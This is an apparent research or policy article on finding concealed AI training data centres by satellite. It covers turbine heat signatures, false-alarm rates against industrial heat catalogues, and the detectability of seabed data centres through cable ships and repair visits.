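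The size of site that matters also shrinks as AI training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, reducing the site's power from 10 MW to 1 MW.

### Does on-site generation make a remote site easier to see?

A gas plant should make a large site easier to notice, because turbine stacks are hot. Eight stacks, the number at Vantage's Virginia site, would raise the temperature recorded in one 375 m VIIRS pixel at night by about 21 °C if the visible metal were at 500 °C, or 5 °C if it were at 300 °C.

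A 10 MW site might need only one turbine, which would warm the pixel by less than 4 °C, or by 0.7 °C with the cooler metal. Turbine heat therefore helps least with the small sites that are already hard to find in optical images. Piston engines and fuel cells would be even harder to find this way.

Hot stacks could also narrow the search. The Nightfire catalogue lists about 20,000 industrial heat sources worldwide, and finding 20 sites among those is much easier than finding them among a million buildings. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 20 false alarms. But most of the catalogue is flares and other industrial sites, which are harder to distinguish from AI compute sites than random buildings are. If that raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, there would again be about 1,000 false alarms.

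A new turbine plant stands out in an empty desert, particularly if no power lines lead away from it, but in a gas field it would be one of many similar plants.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site generating its own power off the grid can't be found by searching electricity records. Private gas plants are also becoming less suspicious because so many developers are planning them. Turbines may therefore make a large remote site easier to notice without helping an analyst identify it as an AI compute site.

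### Data centres under water

A data centre on the seabed is the extreme case for thermal detection, because it releases all its heat without warming any surface that a satellite can record. Teague and colleagues considered a submerged cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, using 150 to 200 MW. Its 75 to 100 capsules would be spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares at a depth of about 35 m. They think thermal detection is unlikely except in shallow, calm water, because currents would dilute the warmth, as in the earlier calculation.

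A sharper thermal satellite would not solve this. Measuring sea temperature accurately requires two longwave bands, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air. HotSat-2 has only a mid-wave camera. A map of relative warmth would not need that correction, but analysts would still have to distinguish a rise of about 0.3 °C from natural patches of warm water. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect the capsules at that depth either.

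Construction would be much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a cluster would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels.

Repairs could also reveal the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many interruptions need no physical repair, but ships could have to keep returning to the same patch of sea for those that do.

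Nobody has built a data centre close to this size under water. A partly submerged one near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, so a 200 MW cluster would be almost 90 times larger. Teague and colleagues think a country that wanted to hide a data centre would be more likely to put it underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They expect such a site to be easier to detect than an underwater one once it is running, but to attract much less attention during construction.
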